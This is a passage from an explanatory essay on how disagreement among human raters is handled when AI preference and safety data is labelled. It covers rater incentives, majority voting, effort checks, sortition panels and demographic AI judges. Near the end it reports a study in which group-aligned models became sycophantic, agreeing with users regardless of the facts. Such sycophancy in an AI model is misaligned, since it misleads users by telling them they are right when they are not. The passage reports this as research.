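The case for removing disagreement is strongest when a task has a standard outside the worker's own opinion, such as the official guideline for a drug dose. A company's content rules can work the same way. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, call this approach prescriptive and give the example of LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, whose raters judged safety by objectives based on Google's own principles. A rater who sincerely applied a personal idea of safety instead would still be doing the job badly. Someone might reasonably object to Google's rules, but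 having individual raters depart from them at random would be a poor way to change them.

In the alternative, descriptive approach, requesters leave terms such as "harmful" undefined because they want to know how different people understand them. The case for keeping disagreement is strongest here, because hiring more careful workers won't remove real differences of opinion, and selecting workers who agree would only hide them.

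Workers may also hide their disagreement. Munir and colleagues describe workers who give the answer they think the requester wants because they can't afford to lose the pay. High agreement can then mean that workers are good at guessing the expected answer. Requesters encourage this guessing when they reject work that disagrees with the majority.

Many disputes about harm involve both knowledge and values. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Suppose a tenth of workers belong to the group that a coded insult targets. If 80% of them and 20% of the others flag it, only 26% of all workers will flag it, and a majority vote will label it harmless. But the workers from the targeted group may know what the phrase means, which would make them the specialists on this item. A platform that matched items to relevant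 experience would send it to them, so choosing workers for skill and choosing them for diversity would favor the same people in this case.

The DICES conversations are harder to classify. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate sincere disagreement from careless work or badly designed questions. But the experts recorded their reasons, so researchers could show the raters why an expert called a conversation unsafe and ask them to judge it again. If most changed their minds, they had probably missed something. If most understood the reason and still disagreed, the expert's label would look more like a policy choice.

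No group of judges can pick a chatbot that everyone likes best. Kirk and colleagues simulated different groups of PRISM participants choosing one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the public tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group of 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, the public was more satisfied on average than with the representative group, but non-white Americans were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the models they saw, usually four.

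### Checking workers without choosing their opinions

A requester can check whether workers are making an effort without testing whether they agree. In HUMAINE, an AI system checked for one-word messages, copied text and random changes of subject. It warned participants and gave them a chance to improve. The researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants could stay in the study whichever model they preferred. However, the check can't identify someone who chats properly and then votes at random.

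Even a check on effort can change who is in the sample. With such a check, the DICES researchers removed 19 of their 123 raters, including six of the 29 Black raters and five of the 30 white raters. They removed none of the 22 Latino raters. With groups this small, the differences may be due to chance. A requester can still count how many raters a filter removes from each group and replace them with raters from the same group who pass the check.

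A developer that keeps each worker's answer can decide later how to handle disagreement. For InstructGPT, OpenAI usually collected only one worker's opinion of each comparison to save money, so nobody can tell which comparisons people would have disagreed on. Meta's researchers had at least ten people judge each of more than 2,500 sets of replies in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. A developer could train models on the majority view, the average or the full range of those opinions, and compare them.

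Another option is to give the decision to a panel that represents the public, chosen partly by lot like a jury. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared models trained on the preferences of such panels with models trained on the preferences of everyone in the available pool. The models trained on the panels' preferences ranked higher, and their advantage grew with model size. So a developer may do better by leaving out some answers from groups that are already well represented, even though this leaves less data to train on.

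Developers could also make a separate version of a model for each group, as OpenAI's researchers suggested in 2022. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with four models and 13 demographic groups. With the same budget for each group, the models came to represent some groups' opinions much better than others'. The training also changed how readily the models agreed with users regardless of the facts, and the effect varied by group. A version that reflects a group's values more closely could therefore also be more likely to tell its members that they are right when they aren't.

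The cheapest option is to skip recruitment and ask an AI judge to answer as a member of a demographic group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this with 11 demographic profiles. Giving the judges a profile often brought their politeness ratings closer to people's, but mainly because the judges had been rating everything as too impolite and the profiles raised all their ratings. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average, about as many as expected by chance.
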